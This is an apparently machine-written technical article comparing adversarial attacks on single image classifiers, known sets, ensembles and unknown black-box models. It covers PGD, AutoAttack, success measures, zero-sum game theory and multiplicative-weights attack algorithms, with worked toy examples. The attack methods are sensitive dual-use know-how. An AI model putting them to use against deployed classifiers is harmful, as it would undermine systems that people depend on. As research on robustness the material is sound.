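# Attacks on sets and ensembles of classifiers compared with attacks on a single black-box model

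## Three attack problems: one known model, a known set, one unknown model

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a neural network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda mislabels it after a change too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described such changes in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and found that a change computed for one network could also fool another network trained on a different part of the data.

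An attacker may therefore not need access to the system under attack, so the subject belongs to computer security as much as to machine learning. The term "adversarial attack" covers several problems. The attacker may know everything about one classifier, may know several classifiers and need a single change to the input that fools all of them, or may target one classifier without being able to inspect it. Papers on these problems share algorithms and vocabulary, so readers can easily apply a result from one problem to another, where it may be false.

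### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns a label. An image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these numbers. A neural network turns this list, $x$, into one score for each possible label, called a *logit*, and returns the label with the highest score. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the top score.

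A *loss* measures how badly the model does on an input whose right label is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(x, y) = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit for label $j$. It is close to zero when the right label's logit far exceeds the others, and it grows as a rival overtakes. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes: for each number in the image, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

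An *adversarial perturbation* is a vector $\delta$ such that the model mislabels $x + \delta$. Without a limit on $\delta$, finding one would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a bus. The error is puzzling because it persists even when the two pictures look identical to the human eye, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore set a *budget* $\varepsilon$, the largest size that $\delta$ may have, measured with a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number.

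Perturbation budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, allowed an $\ell_2$ length of 0.8 on photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of attacks on unseen models, set an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255, or about 0.06 per colour value. A perturbation that changed every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by that much would have an $\ell_2$ length of about 24, roughly thirty times Perdomo and Singer's limit. Both norms are also only rough measures of how visible a perturbation is to people.

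### Attacking one known model

In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows every parameter of the model. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, which computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and answers according to the sign. Its decision boundary is flat, so the shortest way across is the perpendicular. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the $\ell_2$ step exactly:

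$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The function $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ equals 8 at the input $(3, 1)$. The weight vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the boundary lies $8/5 = 1.6$ away and the shortest step to it is $(-0.96, -1.28)$. The attacker must go slightly further to cross it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest single change, so under that norm both coordinates should move equally, by $8/7 \approx 1.14$ each. Every attack fails if the budget is below the distance to the boundary, and some attack succeeds if it is above, a certainty that is rare outside linear models.

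The $\ell_\infty$ case also helps explain why such small changes suffice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that moving every input of a linear model by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The total shift therefore grows with $n$ even though each input still changes by only $\varepsilon$. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this attack raised the error to 99%.

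Neural networks are not linear, but close to a given input they behave roughly as if they were. Goodfellow and colleagues' *gradient-sign step* exploits this:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

It needs one gradient computation. For logistic regression it is the most damaging perturbation the budget allows, but for a nonlinear network it is an approximation that can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) addresses this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. Its $\ell_\infty$ form runs as follows.

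1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of its slope.
4. Project back: wherever the total change to a number exceeds $\varepsilon$, cut it to $\varepsilon$, and keep every colour value between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds. If time allows, restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

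For an $\ell_2$ budget, step 3 follows the gradient itself, and step 4 shrinks any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) points out that the name is a little unfortunate, because "projected gradient descent" (PGD) already meant a much more general optimisation method. It also notes that an older attack, the basic iterative method or iterative gradient-sign method, differs from PGD only in starting at $x$ itself.

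Gradient attacks work better when they take several small steps instead of one large one. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, one gradient-sign step fooled ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 49.2% of test images, and ten smaller steps with the same total budget fooled it on 99.6%.

PGD may not find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, saw the final losses cluster tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found cases where PGD fails badly. One published model had logits so large that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero, and PGD made no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's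 decisions, made the attack work. *Robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack, is therefore an upper estimate of the model's true robustness, since a better attack can only lower it.

### The possible targets

When there is more than one model, "fooling the classifier" is ambiguous. The targets differ in what the attacker knows and in whether the attacker or the defender must commit first.

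| Target | What the attacker knows | Order of moves | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known model | All its parameters | The defender fixes the model, then the attacker picks a perturbation | The model errs |
| Known set | All parameters of every member, but not which one will judge | The attacker commits, then the defender picks the judging model | Even the member that holds up best errs often |
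| Combined ensemble | Every member and the rule that combines them | The defender fixes everything, then the attacker picks | The one combined decision is wrong |
| Randomised ensemble | Every member and its probability, but not the draw | The defender fixes the probabilities, the attacker picks, then chance selects a model | Expected accuracy falls |
| One unknown model | Stand-in models, the target's answers, or both | The defender fixes the target; the attacker commits blind or adapts to its answers | The target errs |

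Perdomo and Singer study the *known set* problem. They justify assuming full knowledge by noting that many practitioners download pretrained networks, which attackers can download too. Their attacker may keep several perturbations and draw one at random, which helps when no single perturbation fools every model in the set. They analyse the problem as a game in which both sides randomise.

A *combined ensemble* averages its members' outputs or puts them to a vote. It gives one answer by a fixed rule, so it is in effect one larger known model. Perdomo and Singer show for linear classifiers that fooling the ensemble is not the same as fooling its members. Suppose three models give the right label a lead of 1, 1 and −5 over its only rival. The average lead is −1, so an ensemble that averages them is wrong even though two of its three members are right. With more than two labels, an ensemble can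 also be right when its members are wrong. If two members favour different wrong labels, the right label may come second in both but first in the average.

A *randomised ensemble* draws one of its models at random for each input. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) defines it by a list of models with fixed probabilities, and requires the draw to be independent of the input so that no attacker can tamper with it. Any perturbation that lowers the expected accuracy counts as adversarial, so an attack on two equally likely models succeeds if it fools one of them, which halves the expected accuracy. Against a known set, the same perturbation fails because the defender can choose the other model after the attacker has chosen the perturbation.

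An attack on *one unknown model* is a *black-box* attack and takes two forms. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker makes the perturbation on *surrogates*, which are models the attacker controls, and then tries it on the target. In a *query attack*, the attacker submits inputs to the target and uses its outputs, which may be full scores or only the top label, to improve the perturbation step by step. An attack can combine both forms. Kurakin and colleagues describe attackers who use queries to train a copy of the target and then attack the copy. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, also lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

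Perdomo and Singer explicitly distinguish attacking a known set from attacking an unknown model, even though attackers of an unknown model often use several surrogates. The members of a known set are the targets, so the attacker can check the result against each of them. Surrogates only provide evidence about another model, and the quality of that evidence varies widely. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of perturbations that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

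An attack's success on the known model is a poor guide to its success on an unknown one. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but the same perturbed images fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time. The single gradient-sign step was much weaker on ResNet-50 but fooled the transformer on 11.9% of images. It also beat the ten-step attack on all seven undefended networks not used to make the perturbations. The comparison covers only one surrogate and one perturbation budget.

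### Counting successes against several models

Three measures are common for attacks on a set of models. *Mean accuracy* is the average of the members' accuracies under attack, and *maximum accuracy* is the highest of them. For both, a lower value means a stronger attack. The *all-model success rate* is the share of inputs for which a single perturbation fools every member, so a higher value means a stronger attack.

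They can give different results. In this invented example, two attacks, P and Q, each produce one perturbation for each of ten images, and three models, A, B and C, classify the perturbed images.

| Images | Models still right under P | Models still right under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | C | A |
| 4–6 | C | B |
| 7–10 | none | C |

| Measure | P | Q | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 20% | 33% | P |
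| Maximum accuracy | 60% | 40% | Q |
| All-model success rate | 40% | 0% | P |

Attack P reduces A and B to very low accuracy but leaves C at 60%. Attack Q leaves no model above 40%, but it never fools all three on the same image. Which attack is better depends on how the defender chooses a model. P lowers accuracy more if the defender picks one at random, while Q lowers it more if the defender must choose a single model for all ten images.

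Perdomo and Singer calculate maximum accuracy by taking the maximum separately for each image and then averaging, which in effect lets the defender change models between images. When the attack is one fixed perturbation per image, their figure equals one minus the all-model success rate, so P would score 60% and Q 100%. This equality no longer holds when the attacker randomises. If one perturbation fools only model A and another fools only model B, an attacker who picks between them at random with equal probability limits each model to 50% accuracy, although the all-model success rate is zero.

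Real experiments also show that the ranking of two attacks can reverse between mean and maximum accuracy. Against five linear classifiers of handwritten digits, Perdomo and Singer's best single perturbation left a mean accuracy of 12% and a maximum of 30%. Their randomised attack left a slightly higher mean, 13.4%, but a much lower maximum, 16.8%.

Mean accuracy across a set of models can hide how often an attack fails on at least one of them. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an attack that gave equal weight to four digit classifiers. It reduced two of them to about 1% accuracy or less, while the others kept 35% and 41%. The mean accuracy was 19%, but the attack fooled all four models on only 48% of the images.

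### Two confusions of name

An *ensemble of attacks* combines several attack methods, which is different from attacking an ensemble of models. The best-known example is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built as a standard test for one model at a time. It runs four methods: two automated variants of PGD with different losses, a method that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and Square Attack, a query attack that uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four methods does, whereas an attack on a known set of models needs one perturbation that works on every model.

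The full battery is worth running because its methods fail in different cases. On one defended network, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 89% accuracy, while a variant with another loss reduced it to zero. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components. It is still widely used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark.

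The abbreviation "APGD" causes worse trouble, because it stands for three algorithms.

- For Croce and Hein it means *Auto-PGD*, an attack on a single model that adjusts its own step size. It supplies two of AutoAttack's four components.
- For Dbouk and Shanbhag it means *adaptive PGD*, which applies PGD to the average of the members' losses, weighted by their probabilities. *Expected-loss PGD* is a clearer name. Their later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), traces the method to Pinot and colleagues in 2020 and splits it into APGD-L, which averages the losses, and APGD-S, which averages the models' output probabilities.
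- For Wang and colleagues in 2019 it means *alternating one-step projected gradient descent*. This min-max attack alternates between a step on the perturbation and a step that shifts weight towards the models it has not yet fooled.

The difference matters when one of these papers reports that an attack failed. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, against a randomised ensemble, expected-loss PGD (which they call "APGD") can miss an adversarial perturbation that exists. Their theorem is not evidence against Auto-PGD on a single network.

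## Theory of the best attack on a known set

An attacker who faces a known set has to commit to an attack before learning which member will judge the result. Perdomo and Singer define the best attack accordingly. Take one input $x$ with right label $y$, a finite set $\mathcal{C}$ of $n$ classifiers, and a budget $\varepsilon$. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $q$ over perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ and draws one perturbation $v$ from it. The *0-1 loss* $\ell(c, x+v, y)$ is 1 if classifier $c$ mislabels $x+v$ and 0 otherwise, so its average over the draws is the probability that $c$ errs. The best attack is

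$$q^\star = \arg\max_{q}\ \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\big[\ell(c, x+v, y)\big].$$

The minimum selects the classifier that errs least often, and the attacker picks $q$ to make even that classifier err as often as possible.

### The attack as a zero-sum game

The defender has a choice too, namely a distribution $p$ over the classifiers. Let $M(p, q)$ be the probability of an error when the defender draws a classifier from $p$ and the attacker draws a perturbation from $q$. The attacker wants this number high and the defender wants it low. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game is *zero-sum*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies $(p^\star, q^\star)$ from which neither side can profitably depart alone, and it satisfies

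$$\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} M(c, q^\star) = \max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon} M(p^\star, v) = \lambda.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *value* of the game. An attacker who plays $q^\star$ makes every classifier err with probability at least $\lambda$, and a defender who plays $p^\star$ keeps the error at or below $\lambda$ for every perturbation.

An equilibrium always exists for a finite set of classifiers, regardless of their internal structure. The payoff depends only on which classifiers are right and which are wrong, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* uses the fact that $n$ classifiers allow at most $2^n$ such patterns. The attacker needs only one perturbation for each pattern, so the game reduces to a finite table of payoffs. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in randomised strategies for every such table.

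A small example shows why the attacker may have to randomise. The input is the origin of a plane, and its correct label is −1. Classifier 1 has the score $v_1 - 0.8$ and classifier 2 has the score $v_2 - 0.8$. Each classifier outputs +1, the wrong label, when its score is positive.

| Perturbation | $\ell_2$ length | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | wrong | right |
| (0, 1) | 1 | right | wrong |
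| (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | right | right |
| (0.849, 0.849) | 1.2 | wrong | wrong |

With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, no perturbation fools both classifiers, because both coordinates would have to exceed 0.8, which requires a length above $0.8\sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$. An attacker who commits to (1, 0) always fools classifier 1, but the defender can use classifier 2 and make no errors. Perturbing both coordinates equally is worse, since (0.707, 0.707) fools neither classifier.

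A fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) does better, because it holds each classifier to 50% accuracy. A defender who also tosses a fair coin limits every perturbation to an expected error of 50%, so no attack can improve on the coin toss, and the value of the game is 1/2.

Randomising helps the attacker only in a middle range of budgets. With a budget of up to 0.8, the attacker can fool neither classifier, and the value is 0. Above 1.13, a single vector, such as (0.849, 0.849) for a budget of 1.2, fools both classifiers, so the attacker doesn't need to randomise. The range also depends on the norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 allows the perturbation (1, 1), which fools both classifiers, so this example has no middle range under that norm.

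Suppose an attacker can fool each of $n$ classifiers separately. If the attacker picks one such perturbation per classifier and draws uniformly from these $n$, every classifier errs with probability at least $1/n$. The attacker can do no better if no perturbation fools two classifiers at once. If one classifier resists every perturbation within the budget, the minimum error probability across the set is 0, however weak the others are.

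*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) calls the situation in the example a *matching penny configuration*, after a coin game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Its gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest total probability of the classifiers that one perturbation can fool together. For a defender who tosses a fair coin, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The paper proves that a randomised ensemble's expected error under the best attack equals the average of its members' errors under attack minus the average gap. In the example this is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, the value already found.

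*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* proves that the defender's best mixture of two classifiers is either an even split or one classifier alone. The even split is strictly better if and only if the share of inputs in a matching penny configuration exceeds the difference between the two classifiers' error rates under attack. The theorem holds for any pair of classifiers and any closed and bounded set of perturbations, but it assumes an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation.

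In some games between attacker and defender, the attacker does not need to randomise. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study one classifier whose boundary is flat near each input, and let the defender add a perturbation as well. They prove that a fixed gradient step is the attacker's best reply to every defence, because a single flat boundary has one best direction of attack whatever the defender adds. Randomising helps in the example with two classifiers because each has its own best direction and the attacker cannot go far enough in both.

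### When the defender sees the perturbed input

The coin toss works because the defender chooses a classifier without seeing how the coin landed. The defender may know the distribution $q$, but not the perturbation drawn from it. If the defender could inspect $x+v$ first, and always recognised which classifier to trust, the minimum would move inside the average:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\Big[\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ell(c, x+v, y)\Big] = \max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon}\ \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ell(c, x+v, y).$$

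A perturbation would then count only if it fooled every member at once, and randomising would not help the attacker. In the example, the value falls from 1/2 to 0 for a budget of 1 and stays at 1 for a budget of 1.2.

That formula assumes the defender knows the right label. A real defender who receives the point (1, 0) does not know that it started at the origin, only that one classifier outputs +1 and the other −1. The defender therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, and fixing that rule turns the set into a combined ensemble, in effect one known model. Choosing −1 whenever the two disagree would withstand attacks with a budget of 1 here, but would mislabel any genuine +1 input near (1, 0).

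Perdomo and Singer compute the attack separately for each input and say this loses no generality. That is true only if the defender can make a new choice for each input, rather than one choice for the whole dataset. The same condition applies to their per-image maximum accuracy.

### Why attacking an average can miss members

Averaging the classifiers' scores and attacking the combined ensemble is a shortcut that can go wrong, even in the two-classifier example, because the average depends on the scale of each score. Multiplying classifier 1's score by 5 gives $5(v_1 - 0.8)$, which has the same sign as before, so none of its decisions change. At (1, 0) the two scores are now 1.0 and −0.8, with an average of 0.1. The ensemble wrongly outputs +1, while classifier 2 is still right. On the original scale the average would have been −0.3, and the ensemble would have been right as well.

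The shortcut still fails with a larger budget. With a budget of 1.2, the strongest attack on the rescaled ensemble moves along the direction (5, 1) to about (1.18, 0.24). This fools the ensemble and classifier 1 but not classifier 2, although (0.849, 0.849) would fool both classifiers and the ensemble.

In an appendix on why ensembles fail at white-box attacks, Perdomo and Singer use linear classifiers with two labels to trace the problem to two features of the average. First, a few confident members can outweigh the rest, so Perdomo and Singer call the ensemble "only as good as its weakest weighted majority". Second, the gradient is misleading because, until the ensemble errs, every member contributes to it, including those the perturbation already fools. In the example, the attack continues along (5, 1) after $v_1$ has passed 0.8, when only $v_2$ still needs to grow.

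They address this by averaging the classifiers' losses instead of their scores, using the *reverse hinge loss*, $\max\{y f(x+v), 0\}$ for a classifier with score $f$. The attacker tries to lower this loss, which reaches zero once the classifier errs, so that classifier stops contributing to the gradient. With a budget of 1.2, the gradient turns entirely towards $v_2$ once classifier 1 errs. For linear classifiers, minimizing the average loss is a convex problem.

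Perdomo and Singer have only indirect support for this explanation in deep networks. They compared saliency maps for five networks and their ensemble. These maps mark the pixels that most affect a network's score. Some regions that were important to individual networks were fainter in the ensemble's map.

Averaging losses can still fail when no perturbation fools every classifier. On the original scale and with a budget of 1, the average cross-entropy loss is about 0.65 at (0.707, 0.707) and 0.58 at (1, 0). An attack that maximises this average perfectly will therefore end at the first point and fool neither classifier. The reverse hinge loss leads to the same point. The average 0-1 loss ranks the two points correctly, with 0 at the first and 1/2 at the second, but it gives gradient methods no useful gradient.

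*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) explains the failure geometrically. The gradient of an averaged loss is a sum of the members' gradients with positive weights, so following it amounts to attacking all members together. This works if the members' weak regions line up, but otherwise the attack can miss all of those regions. Attacking the members one at a time would find (1, 0) in the example, but it can overlook a small region where several members err. When Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied the angle between two linear boundaries from 0 to 180 degrees, neither approach was better at every angle.

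### Multiplicative weights, line by line

The optimal attack requires finding both the right perturbations and the probability of using each. Perdomo and Singer use *multiplicative weights update*, a standard method for solving zero-sum games. It needs a subroutine that returns a *best response*, the single perturbation that does the most harm to the classifiers under a given weighting.

1. Give every classifier the same weight, $p_1 = (1/n, \dots, 1/n)$.
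2. In round $t$, find the best response $v_t$ to the current weights $p_t$, which is the perturbation within the budget that maximises the total weight of the classifiers it fools.
3. Multiply the weight of each classifier that $v_t$ fools by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number of at most 1/2. Leave the other weights alone, then rescale them all to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds.
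5. Return the list $v_1, \dots, v_T$. The attack is to draw one of these perturbations at random, each with probability $1/T$. The average of the weights $p_1, \dots, p_T$ approximates the defender's best mixture.

In the example with a budget of 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, both weights start at 0.5. The two best responses tie, and we assume the subroutine returns (1, 0). This fools classifier 1, so its weight drops to 0.475, and rescaling makes the weights 0.487 and 0.513. Classifier 2 is now heavier, so the next best response is (0, 1), which makes the weights equal again. The responses keep alternating. After any even number of rounds, the list contains equal numbers of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the fair coin toss.

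The guarantee follows from a short argument. Multiplicative weights perform nearly as well for the defender, over all the rounds together, as any fixed distribution $p$ chosen in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p_t, v_t) \le (1+\beta) \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p, v_t) + \frac{\ln n}{\beta}.$$

Each $v_t$ is a best response, so every term on the left is at least $\lambda$. Dividing by $T$, and using the fact that no loss exceeds 1, gives

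$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p, v_t) + \beta + \frac{\ln n}{\beta T}.$$

With $\beta = \delta/2$ and $T = \lceil 4 \ln n / \delta^2 \rceil$, the last two terms sum to at most $\delta$, so the attack makes every classifier err with probability at least $\lambda - \delta$.

For five classifiers and $\delta = 0.1$, this requires 644 rounds. The number grows slowly with the size of the set, to 2,764 rounds for a thousand classifiers, but halving $\delta$ quadruples it. Perdomo and Singer ran 30 rounds in their experiments, with $\beta = \sqrt{\ln n / T}$. For five classifiers, the same argument guarantees only that the attack is within 0.46 of the value, so the justification for stopping at 30 is the convergence they observed.

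The theorem assumes a finite set, losses between 0 and 1, and an exact best response in every round, but nothing about the classifiers themselves. Any difficulty in attacking a particular kind of classifier therefore arises in step 2.

### Label regions and the exact best response

Perdomo and Singer reduce the attacker's search for a best response from a continuous space of perturbations to a finite set of regions. With $k$ possible labels, $n$ classifiers can give at most $k^n$ combinations of answers. Each combination defines a region of the input space, and the example has four such regions. The weighted error is constant within a region, so the attacker needs to know only which regions it can reach within the budget.

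| Answers of classifiers 1 and 2 | Shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation into the region | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | just over 0.8 | $p[1]$ |
| −1, +1 | just over 0.8 | $p[2]$ |
| +1, +1 | just over 1.13 | 1 |

With a budget of 1, the attacker can use any of the first three rows, so the best response is to fool whichever classifier has more weight. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can also use the last row, which is the best response to every weighting.

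For linear classifiers the regions are convex, so the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. If a label has a classifier's highest score at both ends of the line, it also has the highest score at every point between them, because linear scores change at a constant rate along the line. Finding the shortest perturbation $v$ into a region is then the standard problem of minimising $\|v\|_2^2$ subject to linear inequalities. Each classifier contributes $k-1$ of these inequalities, one for each label that must score lower than the label it assigns in that region.

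The attacker finds the exact best response by solving this problem for every region, discarding the solutions that exceed the budget, and keeping the one with the highest weighted error. The theorem applies to linear classifiers with any number of labels. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker checks whether each region contains a point within the budget, which again involves only linear constraints.

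The shortest perturbations do not depend on the weights, so an attacker can compute them once and reuse them in every round. With a complete list of them, the attacker could even solve the game exactly by linear programming, without multiplicative weights. But the list can be too long to compute, because it needs one perturbation per region. Five classifiers that each distinguish three digits have up to 243 regions, and five classifiers with a thousand labels each have up to $10^{15}$.

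The search remains difficult even if the regions are grouped by which models answer correctly, which gives at most 32 groups for five models. With more than two labels, the set of inputs on which a linear classifier errs is usually not convex, so the search has to go through its convex pieces. In general, the best-response problem is computationally hard as the number of classifiers grows. Neural networks also divide the input space into finitely many label regions, but the boundaries of these regions are curved or jagged, so the exact method does not apply.

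### Optimising with an approximate best response

The same combination of multiplicative weights and a subroutine appears in *robust optimisation*, the search for solutions that perform well under the worst of several objectives. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, consider $m$ loss functions $L_1, \dots, L_m$ with values between 0 and 1. They assume an *α-approximate oracle*: given any weighting of the losses, it returns a solution whose weighted loss is at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible. The losses need not be convex. After $T$ rounds their algorithm returns a distribution $P$ over solutions such that

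$$\max_i\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[L_i(x)] \le \alpha \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{T}}, \qquad \tau = \min_x \max_i L_i(x).$$

For an attack, the solutions are perturbations, and $L_i$ is 1 when classifier $i$ is right. The benchmark $\tau$ is then the best that a *single* perturbation can achieve. In the example with a budget of 1, every perturbation leaves some classifier right, so $\tau = 1$ and the bound is trivial even for a perfect oracle. However, the proof's inequalities still hold if $\tau$ is replaced by the best randomised result, here 1/2, and this stronger version of the theorem covers the coin toss.

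An approximation factor is also a demanding condition when one perturbation fools every classifier. The smallest weighted loss is then 0, and any multiple of 0 is 0, so the oracle must find a perturbation that fools every classifier with positive weight. Chen and colleagues note that their results extend to oracles with an additive error, which suits attacks better. But nobody has proved that PGD on neural networks meets either condition at every weighting. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that ordinary training is an approximate oracle in their own application, which trains networks to read digits under several kinds of corruption.

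Their work also shows when randomisation is unnecessary. If the solutions form a convex set and every loss is convex, the average of the solutions found is also a good solution. This result does not apply to the 0-1 loss, which is not convex. For example, averaging the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which fools neither classifier.

Averaging works in training because the usual losses are convex in a network's *predictions*. In one of the digit experiments, averaging the predictions of 50 trained networks gave a worst-case loss of 0.34, compared with 1.31 for drawing one network at random. A defender can therefore often replace a random draw with an average, but an attacker generally cannot. Finding the best single solution directly is NP-hard in general.

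Chen and colleagues extend the method to infinitely many objectives, indexed by a parameter $w$. They assume that $w$ ranges over a convex set and the loss is concave in $w$ and changes no faster than $w$ does. A finite set fits this description if $w$ is the list of weights on its members. A family of neural networks indexed by their internal parameters generally does not, because a network's errors are not concave in those parameters.

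### Infinite families of classifiers

A defender who can train any network of a given design has infinitely many networks to choose from, so a finite table can no longer list the payoffs. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that its version of the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. It left open whether a randomised equilibrium exists, since the standard theorems need further conditions such as compactness. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) largely settled that question.

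Their game covers a whole distribution of labelled inputs. This matters for a large family, because on a single input with label −1 the defender could simply use a classifier that always answers −1. The defender now picks one distribution over classifiers for all inputs, and the attacker may move each input, at random if desired, by at most $\varepsilon$. Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of play does not affect the value:

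$$\inf_{\mu} \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big] = \max_{Q} \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the defender's distribution over classifiers and $Q$ is the distribution of inputs after the attack. On the left the attacker replies to a known mixture, and a deterministic reply is always enough. Against a defender who tosses a fair coin in the two-classifier example, (1, 0) does as much harm as the attacker's own coin toss. On the right the attacker commits first, and may need to randomise.

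The two-classifier example extends to an infinite family. For every direction in the plane, include a classifier that errs when the perturbation reaches at least 0.8 in that direction. With a budget of 1, a single perturbation can fool only the classifiers whose directions lie within 36.9 degrees of its own, which make up 20.5% of the circle. An attacker who picks a direction uniformly at random makes each classifier err 20.5% of the time, and a defender who picks a classifier uniformly at random keeps the error rate from going any higher. The value is therefore 20.5%, down from 50% against the original pair.

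The theorem requires the loss to be non-negative, bounded and *upper semi-continuous* in the input, meaning that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby. For the 0-1 loss this means counting ties as errors, which affects the examples here only at exact thresholds. With two labels, neural networks with continuous activation functions meet these conditions. Under these conditions, an optimal attack always exists. A best mixture for the defender is guaranteed if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in them. Otherwise, the defender may have only a sequence of ever better mixtures. An approximate equilibrium always exists to any precision, and an exact one exists for finite families.

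Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the defender's mixture over a finite family of $L$ classifiers, but the existence of an equilibrium over an infinite family does not provide a way to compute it. The algorithm also works with an approximate best response. If the approximation changes each classifier's expected loss by at most $\delta$, the error after $T$ rounds is at most $2\delta + 2\sqrt{L/T}$ for losses between 0 and 1. With five classifiers and an exact best response, this bound reaches 0.1 after 2,000 rounds, compared with 644 for multiplicative weights. Both figures are worst-case limits and do not predict which method is faster in practice.

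Other theorems appear to contradict the case for randomising, because they show that an optimal deterministic classifier exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) reconcile the two by pointing out that the deterministic results allow the defender to use almost any classifier, whereas randomising helps within a restricted family. They prove that, for any randomised ensemble on a two-label problem, some deterministic weighted ensemble does at least as well.

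In the original two-classifier example, a rule that outputs +1 only when both classifiers do resists every perturbation of length 1, while the defender's coin toss is wrong half the time. If a family already contains all such combinations of its members, randomising over it doesn't help the defender. The theory is less complete for more than two labels. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study that case, mainly for discrete data distributions.

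## How hard the best attack is to compute

Multiplicative weights turn the search for the best attack into a series of best responses, so how hard the attack is to compute depends on how hard each best response is to compute. For one linear classifier with two labels, a formula gives the shortest perturbation across the boundary. With several linear classifiers, the attacker must also decide which ones to fool together.

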